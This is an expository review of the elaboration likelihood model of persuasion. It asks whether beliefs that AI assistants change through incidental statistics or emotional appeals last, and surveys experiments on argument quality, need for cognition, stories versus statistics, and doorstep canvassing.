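# The elaboration likelihood model and how long beliefs changed by an AI assistant's incidental arguments last

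## What the elaboration likelihood model says and what it would predict about AI

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion from social psychology that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and set out in full in 1986. They wanted to explain why some changes of attitude last and others fade. An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, for or against, while a belief is what the person takes to be true about it. Their explanation is based on elaboration, which is how much a person thinks about the merits of what a message says. People who change their minds because they thought the arguments through should keep the new attitude longer than people who changed because they liked the speaker or noticed that an expert agreed. The theory was developed around human speakers, but researchers increasingly apply it to AI-generated text, as *A Meta-Analysis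 of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) gives an example of an incidental argument. A student tells an AI assistant that depression is making it hard to complete assignments, and asks what to do. The assistant expresses sympathy and recommends finding out what mental health accommodations the school has. It also says that over 20 million US adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40% in a few years. These figures could make the advice more convincing, although nobody told the assistant to convince anyone.

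Influence of this kind on a user's beliefs is incidental persuasion. Directed persuasion comes from an assistant instructed to change the user's mind, openly or covertly. Suppose the student ends the conversation with a better opinion of campus counselling. Will that opinion last a month, and would it have lasted for more or less time if the assistant had left out the figures and relied on sympathy, or on the story of another student who got help? Informational appeals, such as the 40% figure, rely on reasons, facts or statistics. Emotional or social appeals, such as sympathy and the story, rely on feeling, personal stories, praise, rapport or what other people do. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the figures would change the student's opinion for longer, but only under conditions that follow from how the theory works.

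### From message to attitude

By the 1970s psychologists had run many persuasion experiments, but the results conflicted. Attributing a message to an expert, for instance, sometimes made it more persuasive, sometimes made it less persuasive and sometimes made no difference. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed that differences in how much the audience was thinking could explain such results.

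Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold attitudes that are correct by their own standards. Nobody has time to examine every message, so the effort people put in varies. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One person might go to the library, consult a tax attorney and rework their own taxes under the new rules. Another might approve because the Secretary seems credible, or object because they find any tax increase unacceptable.

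Where a person falls between these extremes depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the subject affects the person directly or when they feel responsible for the outcome. It also tends to be higher in people who score high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Ability depends on whether the person can understand the message, whether anything distracts them and how much they already know. Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. The student in the example has strong reasons to care about the answer, but would still not elaborate much if they were exhausted and knew nothing about how campus counselling works.

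Someone with enough motivation and ability compares the message with what they already know, draws inferences and reaches a judgement. The student might wonder whether rising demand shows that counselling helps, or only that the waiting list has grown. Petty and Cacioppo argue that persuasion depends much more on these self-generated thoughts than on how well the person can recall the message. The attitude moves towards the message if the thoughts are mostly favourable and the person stores them in memory, and away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. This is the central route, in which attitude change results from high elaboration of the arguments. The quality of the arguments is decisive on this route, and weak arguments become less persuasive the more carefully people examine them.

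Psychologists use that last fact to measure elaboration. In an argument quality test, they give some people strong arguments for a position and others weak ones. The larger the resulting difference in attitudes between the two groups, the more elaboration they infer.

When people have little motivation or ability to think about a message, argument quality matters less and peripheral cues matter more. A peripheral cue is a feature that persuades people without their examining the arguments, such as the speaker's expertise, a pleasant tune or the number of reasons given. Attitude change that results from such cues or associations, with little elaboration, follows the peripheral route. If there is no cue either, people keep their old attitude or return to it.

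Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum that runs from not thinking about the arguments at all to thinking each one through completely. They use the two routes as names for what typically happens at its ends. Many readers are presumably somewhere in the middle, where arguments and cues both have some effect.

Elaboration also differs from mental effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One knows the subject and weighs each answer against that knowledge. The other has not studied and looks for patterns in the test, reasoning that "a" is seldom right or that "c" has come up twice already. The second student may be working hard, but is not thinking about the subject. Similarly, a listener may notice that a speaker is arguing against their own interest, conclude that the speaker must be honest, and accept the message. Petty and Cacioppo count this as peripheral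 because the listener, despite doing some thinking, has not considered the merits of the case. By the same reasoning, a user who decides that an AI assistant must be impartial because software has nothing to gain has not elaborated on anything the assistant said.

Elaboration can also be biased. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan and have no stake in which bank offers it, so they will probably weigh the offers fairly evenly. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents may be less even-handed, because one of the answers threatens them. Agostinelli and Grube (2002), in *Alcohol Counter-Advertising and the Media*, describe how this bias could defeat a health campaign. A heavy drinker who thinks carefully about a warning may come up with many objections to it and end up more convinced than before that the drinking is fine.

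### One feature, several roles

According to Petty and Cacioppo's third postulate, a feature of a message or its setting can serve as an argument or a cue, change how much people think about the message, or make their thoughts more favourable or unfavourable.

Their example is an imaginary cigarette advertisement. It shows a man and a woman riding through mountains, above a headline about twenty reasons why the brand is best and a list of twenty statements. Smokers over fifty may care most about their health, so the statements can serve as arguments for them if they include something cogent about, say, tar content. Teenage smokers may care more about the image a brand gives them, so the scenery is relevant information for them and could prompt favourable thoughts and a lasting change of attitude. Nonsmokers over fifty have no reason to think about cigarettes, so the scenery may act only as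 a cue and make them like the brand briefly. Teenage nonsmokers may be briefly impressed by the list because there seem to be a lot of reasons.

The same list of reasons, or the same picture, can therefore persuade by either route. Petty and Cacioppo cite research by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono, who showed people coffee advertisements that promised either a cosy evening (an image) or a blend of three flavours (an attribute of the product). People who pay close attention to the impression they make on others were willing to pay more for products after seeing the image advertisements, while people who pay less attention to it were willing to pay more after seeing the attribute advertisements. Petty and Cacioppo regard both groups as taking the central route, because both were trying to judge the product by what mattered to them. They state that people can elaborate on feelings if feelings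 are central to the merits of what they are judging.

Parts of the assistant's reply to the student can therefore play more than one role. The 40% figure may be an argument if the student considers what it implies about counselling, or a cue if the student registers only that the assistant has numbers and so seems to know the subject. It may also catch the attention of a student who was skimming, and so increase elaboration of everything that follows. The figure of 20 million has the form of a statistic, but Poungpeth and colleagues classify it as social proof because it is the number of other people in the same position. The sympathy also has more than one possible role, because it gives the student some information about what it is like to have someone listen, which is arguably one of the main considerations in deciding whether to talk to a counsellor.

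The type of appeal is therefore separate from the route. A researcher can identify the type of appeal by reading the message, whereas the route is how the recipient processed it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a 2026 paper on the persuader's side of the exchange, also treats the elaboration likelihood model as being about how the target processes information, whatever the persuader was doing.

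Poungpeth and colleagues compared the persuasive techniques in assistants' replies with those in human replies. They concluded that human persuasion leans toward the peripheral route, while the persuasion of language models is concentrated along the central route, through logic and evidence. Their comparison supports a conclusion about the appeals in the replies but not about routes, because nobody measured how readers thought about the replies. They caution that finding a persuasive technique in a message does not show that the message persuades, and it likewise does not show which route a reader took.

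Advertising gives a good reason to keep the distinction. Agostinelli and Grube point out that public service announcements full of facts about drunk driving can be so unappealing that viewers never think about them. A celebrity, normally classed as a peripheral cue, might draw in mildly interested viewers and get them to consider the content, or might lead them to accept the message without thinking about it. Agostinelli and Grube don't say which of these happens, and the script alone wouldn't show it.

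### Why thought-out attitudes should last

Petty and Cacioppo's last postulate is about what happens after persuasion. To evaluate an argument, a person has to recall what they already know about the subject, compare the new claim with it and fit the result in. Repeating this process with each further argument strengthens the connections between the person's beliefs about the subject and makes those beliefs more consistent with one another and easier to recall. A cue requires much less thought about the subject. The person may recall their knowledge of it once, to attach a good or bad feeling to it, or not at all, because deciding whether a speaker is credible only requires thinking about the speaker.

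As a result, the model predicts that attitudes formed through elaboration will last longer, resist counter-persuasion better and influence behaviour more. Asked for an opinion a month later, a person who has elaborated can remember either the attitude itself or enough of the reasons to arrive at it again. They can use the same reasons to defend the attitude if somebody attacks it. Because the attitude comes to mind easily, it is also more likely to do so when the person could act on it, such as when the student walks past the counselling centre. Petty and Cacioppo add that people who remember having thought something over may hold the conclusion with more confidence, which would strengthen all three effects. *Consequences of the Route to Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) reviews the relevant experiments.

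The claim has two qualifications that matter for AI. First, it compares people who received the same message and changed their attitudes to the same degree, some by the central route and some by the peripheral route. It does not imply that thoughtful persuasion changes attitudes more to begin with. Petty and Cacioppo call the central route a difficult strategy because the audience must be willing and able to think, and the arguments must then hold up. Second, they write that cues can also produce lasting attitudes but should need more exposures to do so, which is why advertisers repeat their messages. A person who talks to a friendly assistant every day gets that repeated exposure.

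Chaiken (1980) proposed the closely related heuristic-systematic model, which distinguishes systematic processing of a message's content from reliance on simple decision rules, such as agreeing with people one likes. Like the elaboration likelihood model, it suggests that opinion change lasts longer when it comes from the content than when it comes from the source, and Chaiken's experiments gave this some support.

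### The prediction for AI assistants

Applied to incidental persuasion, the theory yields a prediction only through a chain of four claims:

1. In ordinary answers, assistants make informational appeals although nobody has asked them to persuade.
2. Users elaborate on those appeals.
3. The arguments survive the scrutiny, so that users' thoughts about them are mostly favourable.
4. The changed attitude lasts longer than one that an emotional or social appeal has produced.

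A different finding would refute each step of this argument. The claim about what assistants write is the easiest to check, since it needs only a large sample of ordinary conversations. If the assistants' replies were mostly encouragement and rapport, the other steps would rarely apply.

The claim that users elaborate would fail if a test of argument quality found that weak arguments from an assistant moved users as far as strong ones. It would also be doubtful if irrelevant figures worked as well as relevant ones. Users might elaborate because someone who has asked a question about their own life is motivated to think about the answer. But they might not, because people often examine a message more critically once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them, and incidental persuasion doesn't give them that warning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* gives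 the example of followers who start to question an influencer's recommendation when they learn that a company paid for it. The student who wanted advice has no particular reason to be on guard against a statistic about counselling.

If the users who think hardest change their beliefs least, or change them in the opposite direction, that would count against the claim that the arguments survive scrutiny. An argument can survive scrutiny without being true, because scrutiny catches only the flaws that users are able to notice. Petty and Cacioppo mention that experimenters can construct strong arguments by fabricating information if necessary, and a false statistic that a user cannot check may survive scrutiny just as easily.

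The comparison over time is the hardest claim to test. It would fail if emotional or social appeals that were equally persuasive at first left just as much change weeks later. But because the theory allows the same material to play multiple roles, a defender can say that people elaborated on a personal story if it lasts as well as a set of statistics, or that they treated the statistics as a cue if those fade quickly. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists this flexibility among the main criticisms because it makes the theory hard to falsify, though it also reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the central prediction. The defence is legitimate only when researchers have measured elaboration separately, for example with an argument quality test, rather than inferring it from how long the attitude lasted. For the same reason, an experiment in which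 statistics outlast stories supports the theory only weakly if nobody measured how much the participants thought.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion has one route rather than two. In their view, people process arguments and cues in the same way, and the difference lies in how easy the information is to take in. If they are right, a short statistic in a chatbot's answer might be more like a cue than like a long argument, whatever its content.

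Petty and Cacioppo's postulate is about attitudes, whereas an assistant's figures act most directly on beliefs, and either can last without the other. A month later, the student may still believe that demand for counselling has risen by 40% but feel no more inclined to go, or may have forgotten the figure but still think better of counselling. Applying the theory to beliefs is a reasonable extension, but a test has to specify whether it measured attitudes or beliefs.

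### Measuring how long a change lasts

"Lasting longer" can mean two things, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one group reads message A while a control group reads something unrelated, and both groups then immediately rate campus counselling from 0 to 100. The message A group averages 62 and the control group averages 50. The immediate effect is the difference between the two averages, 12 points.

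A month later the researchers ask again. The readers now average 57 and the control group 54, perhaps because the university has been advertising its services. The remaining effect is the difference between the two groups at this follow-up, which is 3 points. Comparing the readers with the original 50 would give 7 points and credit the message with any effect of the advertising.

Retention is the remaining effect divided by the immediate effect. For message A, it is 3 divided by 12, or 25%. Suppose message B had an immediate effect of only 5 points, of which 2.5 remained after a month.

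| Invented example | Immediate effect | Remaining effect after a month | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 points | 3 points | 25% |
| Message B | 5 points | 2.5 points | 50% |

After a month, message A has the larger remaining effect, but message B has higher retention, meaning that more of its immediate effect has lasted. Someone worried about the total influence of assistants on the public will care most about the remaining effect. Petty and Cacioppo's postulate, however, is about durability, and it compares people who changed to the same degree. When two messages have equal immediate effects, both measures rank them the same way. When the immediate effects are unequal, as they usually will be in practice, retention is the closer match to what the theory predicts.

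Which message has the larger effect can also change over time. If both effects kept fading at the same monthly rates, message A's would fall to 0.75 points after two months and message B's to 1.25.

Retention figures are comparable only over the same interval, because a message that keeps 50% of its effect after a day is very different from one that keeps 50% after ten weeks. Retention is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. If a message moved people by 2 points, give or take 2, a remaining effect of 1 point could mean that three quarters of the change was lost or that none was.

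## Laboratory experiments on whether careful thought makes attitude change last

The prediction about durability depends on two claims. The first is that conditions such as personal relevance make people think about the arguments, and the second is that attitudes formed through that thinking last longer than others. Psychologists have tested the first claim far more often, perhaps because testing the second requires them to find their participants again days or weeks later.

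### Arguments, speakers and personal relevance

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the first claim on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each listened on headphones to the same man arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

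The experimenters varied three things. Half the students read that any changes would take effect the following year, so they might have to take the exam themselves, and half read that the changes were ten years away. Half were told that the speech came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard eight strong arguments, and half heard eight weak ones. The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam in standardised units. A separate group that heard no speech averaged −0.18.

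| When the exam would start, and who wrote the speech | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, expert commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, expert commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments produced attitudes about 1.1 units more favourable than weak ones, while an expert source added only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, argument quality made a difference of about 0.3 and expertise about 0.7. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that used sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers.

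The students remembered more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones, but those who remembered more did not agree more. This supports Petty and Cacioppo's view that persuasion depends on people's own thoughts about a message rather than on how well they learn it.

The experiment's strong and weak arguments also differed to some extent in the type of evidence they used, which complicates applying its results to AI. The strong arguments mostly relied on statistics, such as a recovery in falling test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak ones relied more on quotations, opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The experiment shows that motivated students were unimpressed by these anecdotes, but a better anecdote might have done as well as the figures.

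The arguments also changed what students thought of the speaker. On an 11-point scale, students who heard strong arguments rated his qualifications at 7.6, compared with 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. Attributing the speech to the expert commission instead of the high school class raised the rating only from 5.7 to 6.8. Good arguments can apparently make a source seem competent, so a listener who relies on that impression is using a cue that the arguments created.

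### When people count the reasons

Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight because the number can act as a cue. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested this by giving students three or nine arguments that were either all strong or all weak.

*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) summarises a result in which participants who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. For students with little at stake, extra arguments helped even when they were weak. Students with a personal stake were more persuaded when strong arguments were added and less persuaded when weak ones were added.

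A long list of reasons can therefore make a case less persuasive to careful readers. *The paradox of argument strength* describes more recent experiments in which weak arguments for a full-body health check for young adults undermined strong ones. Students rated early detection of heart disease as a strong reason to have the check and a free video on lowering cholesterol as a weak one. Adding the video should improve the case for someone who counts reasons, but may weaken it for someone who weighs them. Any explanation of AI persuasion based on how many claims a system makes is ambiguous in the same way, because extra claims could make the system more or less persuasive.

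### Follow-ups after ten days and two days

Unlike these experiments, Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* measured attitudes again later. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. He gave two or six arguments. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature, which made him likable or unlikable.

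Chaiken varied how much the students thought by telling some that they would discuss the interview's topic at a second session and others that they would discuss something else. About ten days later, an experimenter phoned them, pretended to be running a campus opinion survey, and asked for their opinions again. After exclusions, 183 of the 207 students remained. The effects below are in points on a 15-point scale, relative to students who had read about the other topic.

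| Expected discussion and speaker | Immediate effect | Effect after about ten days | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, likable speaker | 2.48 | 2.78 | 112% |
| Same topic, unlikable speaker | 1.88 | 1.54 | 82% |
| Different topic, likable speaker | 2.59 | 1.65 | 64% |
| Different topic, unlikable speaker | 1.18 | 1.00 | 85% |

The two groups who read the likable speaker's message make the best comparison, because their opinions changed by almost the same amount at first. The group that expected to discuss the topic kept all of the change, while the other group lost more than a third of it, the only statistically significant loss in the table. This pattern is close to what the elaboration likelihood model predicts, although Chaiken was working with a different theory.

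The model implies that the number of arguments should have mattered more, and likability less, to students who expected to discuss the topic. Opinions measured immediately afterwards leaned that way, but neither difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Other measures give better evidence that the groups processed the interview differently. Students who expected to discuss the topic spent longer reading and remembered more arguments. Their opinion change was also more strongly correlated with their favourable thoughts about the message (0.41, compared with 0.20 for the other students).

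A more serious problem is that the discussion had not yet taken place when the experimenter phoned. Students who expected to talk about trimesters had a reason to keep thinking about them for ten days, so their opinions may have lasted because of what they thought afterwards rather than how carefully they had read. They may also have wanted to avoid looking inconsistent. Johnson and Eagly, who carried out a meta-analysis of research on involvement, argue that researchers in different traditions have used "involvement" to mean different things. Expecting to discuss an issue is different from expecting to live with its consequences, and the two may not have the same effect on how long opinions last.

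In 1992, Haugtvedt and Petty showed an advertisement to people who scored high or low on need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking. Both groups liked the product about equally at first, but two days later the high scorers' attitudes had faded less. In a second experiment, high scorers were also better at resisting a message that contradicted the one they had accepted.

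This experiment avoids the problem of the expected discussion, but two days is a very short time. The researchers also could not assign people to enjoy thinking. People who enjoy it may keep thinking about a message after it ends, or differ in other ways that help attitudes last.

### Replication on a larger scale

To interpret their results, Haugtvedt and Petty assume that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, scrutinise arguments more. The classic evidence comes from a 1983 experiment in which Cacioppo, Petty and Morris gave strong or weak arguments for comprehensive exams to students who scored in the top or bottom third on the need for cognition scale. Both groups found the strong arguments more compelling, but the difference was larger among the high scorers.

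Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated a version of this experiment at 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada to test one of the ten effects they studied. Among the 2,365 participants, strong arguments again seemed more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition made no detectable difference to the size of that effect (p = 0.72). The result was similar when they compared only the top and bottom thirds of need for cognition scores, as the original experiment had.

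The replication used a short questionnaire for need for cognition, which was less reliable than the full one (0.67 against 0.87). Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken the effect but doubt that it could have eliminated it in such a large sample. Argument quality also mattered less, explaining 3.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with 59% in the original experiment. If participants hardly noticed the difference between strong and weak arguments, need for cognition had little effect to amplify. But need for cognition did not have more influence at sites where argument quality had a bigger effect, and if anything it had less.

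Petty and Cacioppo responded that the methods of the Many Labs 3 replication had made failure likely. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these criticisms by comparing the replication's procedure with a revised one. They found the original pattern only with the revised procedure.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 participants. Using the revised procedure, they did find that people high in need for cognition responded more to argument quality. The effect was about an eighth as large as in 1983, perhaps partly because the original experiment left out everyone in the middle third. They did not find clear evidence for the reply's main point, that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 version (p = 0.135). They still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples,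 for future research.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that we learn little from a replication whose results have several possible explanations, such as a measure working differently in the new sample. This is a reasonable criticism of Many Labs 3, where both the questionnaire and the arguments performed worse than in the original. It applies less well to the later study, which used the procedure that the theory's defenders had designed and still found a much smaller effect. Need for cognition probably affects how people respond to arguments, but too weakly for a small experiment to detect reliably.

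Personality is only one way to vary elaboration. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which Simply Psychology cites in the model's favour, tested whether argument quality matters more when people process a message more carefully. The results supported this prediction, which is good evidence that the failure in Many Labs 3 doesn't undermine the whole theory. The meta-analysis may still overestimate the average effect, because it would include any exaggeration in the small studies it combines, and the effect of need for cognition shrank considerably once researchers used large samples.

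Individual experiments also disagree. In *The danger of not being typical*, a study of attitudes to a bank, strong messages worked better than weak ones, but giving people a memory task to limit their thinking did not significantly change that advantage. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes "somewhat unstable results" in earlier tests of whether a personal stake leads people to process messages without bias.

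All of this evidence concerns the first claim, that argument quality matters more for some people or under some conditions. Many Labs 3 did not follow up with participants, so even a perfect replication would not have tested whether careful thought makes attitude change last.

### Whether the definition of a strong argument is circular

Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments by first testing a pool of them on other students. They counted an argument as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and as weak if it prompted mostly objections. Critics point out that strong arguments then seem to persuade people who think about them almost by definition. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, complains that researchers have treated argument quality as a convenient tool instead of explaining what makes an argument good.

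A defender can reply that the model's main predictions are about when argument quality matters and how long the effect lasts, not whether strong arguments persuade. The preliminary test does not guarantee that the gap between strong and weak arguments will shrink when the exam is ten years away, or that attitudes will last ten days. One of the model's predictions failed in Many Labs 3, which could not have happened if it were true by definition.

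The reply succeeds for those predictions, but it does not help predict the effect of a new message. Without a preliminary test, the model cannot be used to tell whether a particular statistic in an assistant's answer is a strong argument. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, an experiment on eight political topics also found that agreeing with an argument affected people's ratings of its quality about three times as much as its actual quality did. An argument that one group of students rates as strong may therefore be weak for people who start with a different opinion.

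Some researchers have tried to define argument quality independently. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, distinguish how desirable an argument makes a policy's effects seem from how probable it makes them seem. The promise that an exam will lead to better jobs is attractive whether or not there is good evidence for it. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* concludes that Petty and Cacioppo's experiments mixed desirability and probability. If so, when strong arguments persuade people much more than weak ones, this may be partly because people prefer attractive outcomes, and it is weaker evidence that they checked whether the outcomes were likely.

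### Whether there is only one process

Kruglanski and Thompson object to how experimenters presented the two kinds of information. In the Missouri experiment, students learned about the source from a short description before the recording began, while the arguments took up the speech. The description was quicker to absorb than the arguments, so students with little at stake may simply have used whatever was easiest.

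Kruglanski and Thompson tested this by varying how hard the information was to process. A long description of the speaker's background influenced people who cared about the issue, and brief arguments presented first influenced people who did not. They treat both "an expert supports the exam" and "the exam raised test scores" as evidence.

Petty and Cacioppo's model can accommodate part of this, because it already allows a speaker's background to serve as an argument for someone who thinks about it carefully. Defenders can also point to cues that are hard to regard as evidence. Petty and colleagues cite experiments in which food or pain, presented alongside something, changed people's attitudes to it, even though food gives people no reason to accept a conclusion. Kruglanski and Thompson could answer that people treat the good mood from a snack as information, but that makes "evidence" a very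 broad category.

If persuasion involves only one process, hard thinking could still produce more lasting attitudes than hasty thinking, but it would make no difference whether people thought about the arguments or the speaker. Suppose a user thinks at length about whether an AI assistant is reliable, decides that it is, and accepts what it says about a new tax. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the user's attitude to the tax will fade relatively quickly, whereas a single-process theory gives no reason to expect that. Chaiken's experiment cannot show which theory is right on this point because it gave readers only a short passage from which to judge the administrator.

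### How secure the durability claim is

For messages from humans, these experiments moderately support the claim that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer over a period of days. Two experiments with different methods found differences in the same direction, and Chaiken's compared groups that started with nearly equal changes. But that comparison had only about 45 students per group, and the interaction behind it was barely significant. Neither experiment rules out that attitudes lasted because people kept thinking about the subject later. The claim also lacks a replication on the scale of Many Labs 3, and the results on need for cognition suggest that the true difference may be smaller than the early studies imply.

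Attitude change that depended on a cue could also last for days. Chaiken's students who were least motivated to think, and who read the likable speaker's message, kept 64% of their initial change after about ten days. So the fact that a user still holds a belief a week after a conversation with an assistant is poor evidence that they thought carefully about it.

These results also don't show how much of the opinion change would have remained after a month, because the students were followed up only once, at ten days. If they had kept losing it at the same proportional rate, about a quarter would have remained after 30 days. If most of the fading had happened in the first few days, the figure could have stayed near 64%.

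## Statistics against stories: which kind of message people still act on later

Economists, political scientists and communication researchers have compared statistics with stories, though neither Chaiken nor Haugtvedt and Petty did. Several of the results go against the assumption that the effects of facts last longer than those of feelings.

### Three products and a day's delay

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, asked people online about three imaginary products, such as a restaurant or a video game. Each product had some positive and some negative reviews, and participants estimated the chance that a randomly picked review was positive. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so without further information the sensible estimate was 50%.

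For one product, participants then received a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they received a story that gave the rating from a single review and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a customer called Justin gets stale fish from a rude waiter and vows never to return. Participants learned nothing more about the third product. They gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and accurate estimates improved their chances of winning $30.

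The table shows how far the average estimate moved from 50% in the direction of the evidence. It covers stories whose details matched the rating.

| Evidence | Immediate effect | Effect after a day | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 68% |

The statistics had a slightly larger effect than the stories at first, but less than half as large an effect a day later. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), gives almost the same figures, with the effect of statistics fading by 73% and that of stories by 32%.

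The immediate effect of the statistics is also hard to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model. Someone who hears that 4 of 13 reviews were positive should put the chance of a positive review at roughly a third. Across all the statistics, correct reasoning would have moved estimates by 22.0 points on average, and they moved by 20.6. Participants therefore seem to have considered what the numbers implied, rather than just being swayed by the presence of numbers. If that counts as elaboration, the model implies that its effects should have lasted longer than a day.

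A defender of the model can reply that elaboration makes attitudes last by connecting a message to what people already know. Most people know what bad fish and rude waiters are like, so the story may have given them more to connect than statistics about an imaginary restaurant did.

### Why people lost the statistics

Graeber and colleagues prefer an explanation based on memory. In the second survey, they asked participants to write down anything they remembered about each product. For stories, 61% correctly recalled what type of information they had received and whether it was positive or negative. For statistics, only 27% did, and 7% could give the exact figures.

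The researchers' model assumes that a question about a product brings to mind one memory, and that similar memories compete to be the one. In its simplest form, the chance of retrieving the right memory is

1 ÷ (1 + the total similarity of the competing memories),

where the similarity of each competitor runs from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a statistic about one product has a similarity of 0.5 to the memory of each other product, while a story has a similarity of only 0.1 because its details are distinctive. With three products, people would retrieve the statistic 50% of the time and the story 83% of the time. With six, the figures would be 29% and 67%. With a single product there would be no competition, and people would always retrieve either one.

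When Graeber and colleagues asked about only one product, the effects of stories and statistics faded by almost the same amount. The gap grew with three products and again with six, mostly because people remembered the statistics less well.

Stories also lost their advantage over statistics when participants read several similar ones. In another experiment, participants read three stories, about a café, a restaurant and a bar. The positive story about the bar moved estimates by 18.7 points at first and 4.4 points a day later. This 24% retention was no better than that of statistics in the main experiment. When all three stories were about interior design, retention fell to about 6%. If an assistant illustrated every answer with a similar anecdote, users might soon confuse the anecdotes.

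Emotion seems to explain less of the better recall of stories than one might expect. Around half of the participants who read stories with mixed or neutral details still recalled the type of information and the rating correctly. That is somewhat fewer than for stories with consistent details but far more than for statistics.

### Forgetting the evidence and losing the attitude

In this task, participants who could not recall the type of information or whether it was positive gave estimates that had returned, on average, almost to 50%. Among those who could recall it, stories and statistics had about equally lasting effects on beliefs. Graeber and colleagues conclude in *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2024) that the difference between stories and statistics arises mainly because people fail to retrieve the information at all, rather than remembering it less precisely.

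Attitudes to real subjects may work differently. Petty and Cacioppo argue that people can remember an attitude after forgetting the reasons for it, but participants had little reason to form an attitude to an imaginary restaurant. They had to estimate a number, and only 1.5% mentioned their earlier estimate when they wrote down what they remembered, so most probably made a new estimate from whatever came to mind.

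The student who asked about depression, by contrast, could forget the 40% figure and still have a better opinion of counselling. The 73% loss is therefore a better guide to how quickly people lose beliefs that depend on recalling a particular figure than to how quickly they lose attitudes. It was also measured over a single day, so it is little help in predicting what happens over a month.

### Conversations on the doorstep

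Broockman and Kalla measured attitudes over much longer periods. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), they reported that talking with a door-to-door canvasser in South Florida for about ten minutes reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different. They also gave basic information about who transgender people are, so the experiment could not show which part of the conversation reduced prejudice.

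Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested the contribution of the stories directly. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California spoke to voters about unauthorised immigrants. The canvassers were beginners at this kind of conversation, unlike the professionals whom other researchers have compared with AI. They held one of three conversations:

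- In the full version, canvassers told stories about immigrants they knew, asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, and listened without judging. They also corrected misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies.
- The abbreviated version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the exchange of stories.
- The placebo was a one-minute chat about an unrelated subject.

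The researchers then measured attitudes in online surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing. Compared with the placebo, the full conversation slightly increased support for inclusive policies, by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. Averaged over the surveys, the share of policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect.

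Stories appear to have worked better than arguments in this experiment, but the result does not test the claim about durability, because the arguments alone produced no measurable change that could last or fade. The experiment does show that reasonable arguments from a polite stranger may have no effect on a subject where people already have strong opinions.

No group heard stories without arguments. The stories may have made voters willing to consider arguments they would otherwise have dismissed, in which case the lasting change could have come by the central route. The full conversation also took about 11 minutes rather than 5. It combined stories with sympathetic listening, and either could have contributed.

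In a second experiment, about transgender people, some canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman's experience instead of exchanging personal stories. This had about the same overall effect as a conversation that used both the video and personal stories (0.08 standard deviations), and the effect was still present a month later. Voters do not seem to need to talk about their own lives for the conversation to work. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, also found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about another person's experiences.

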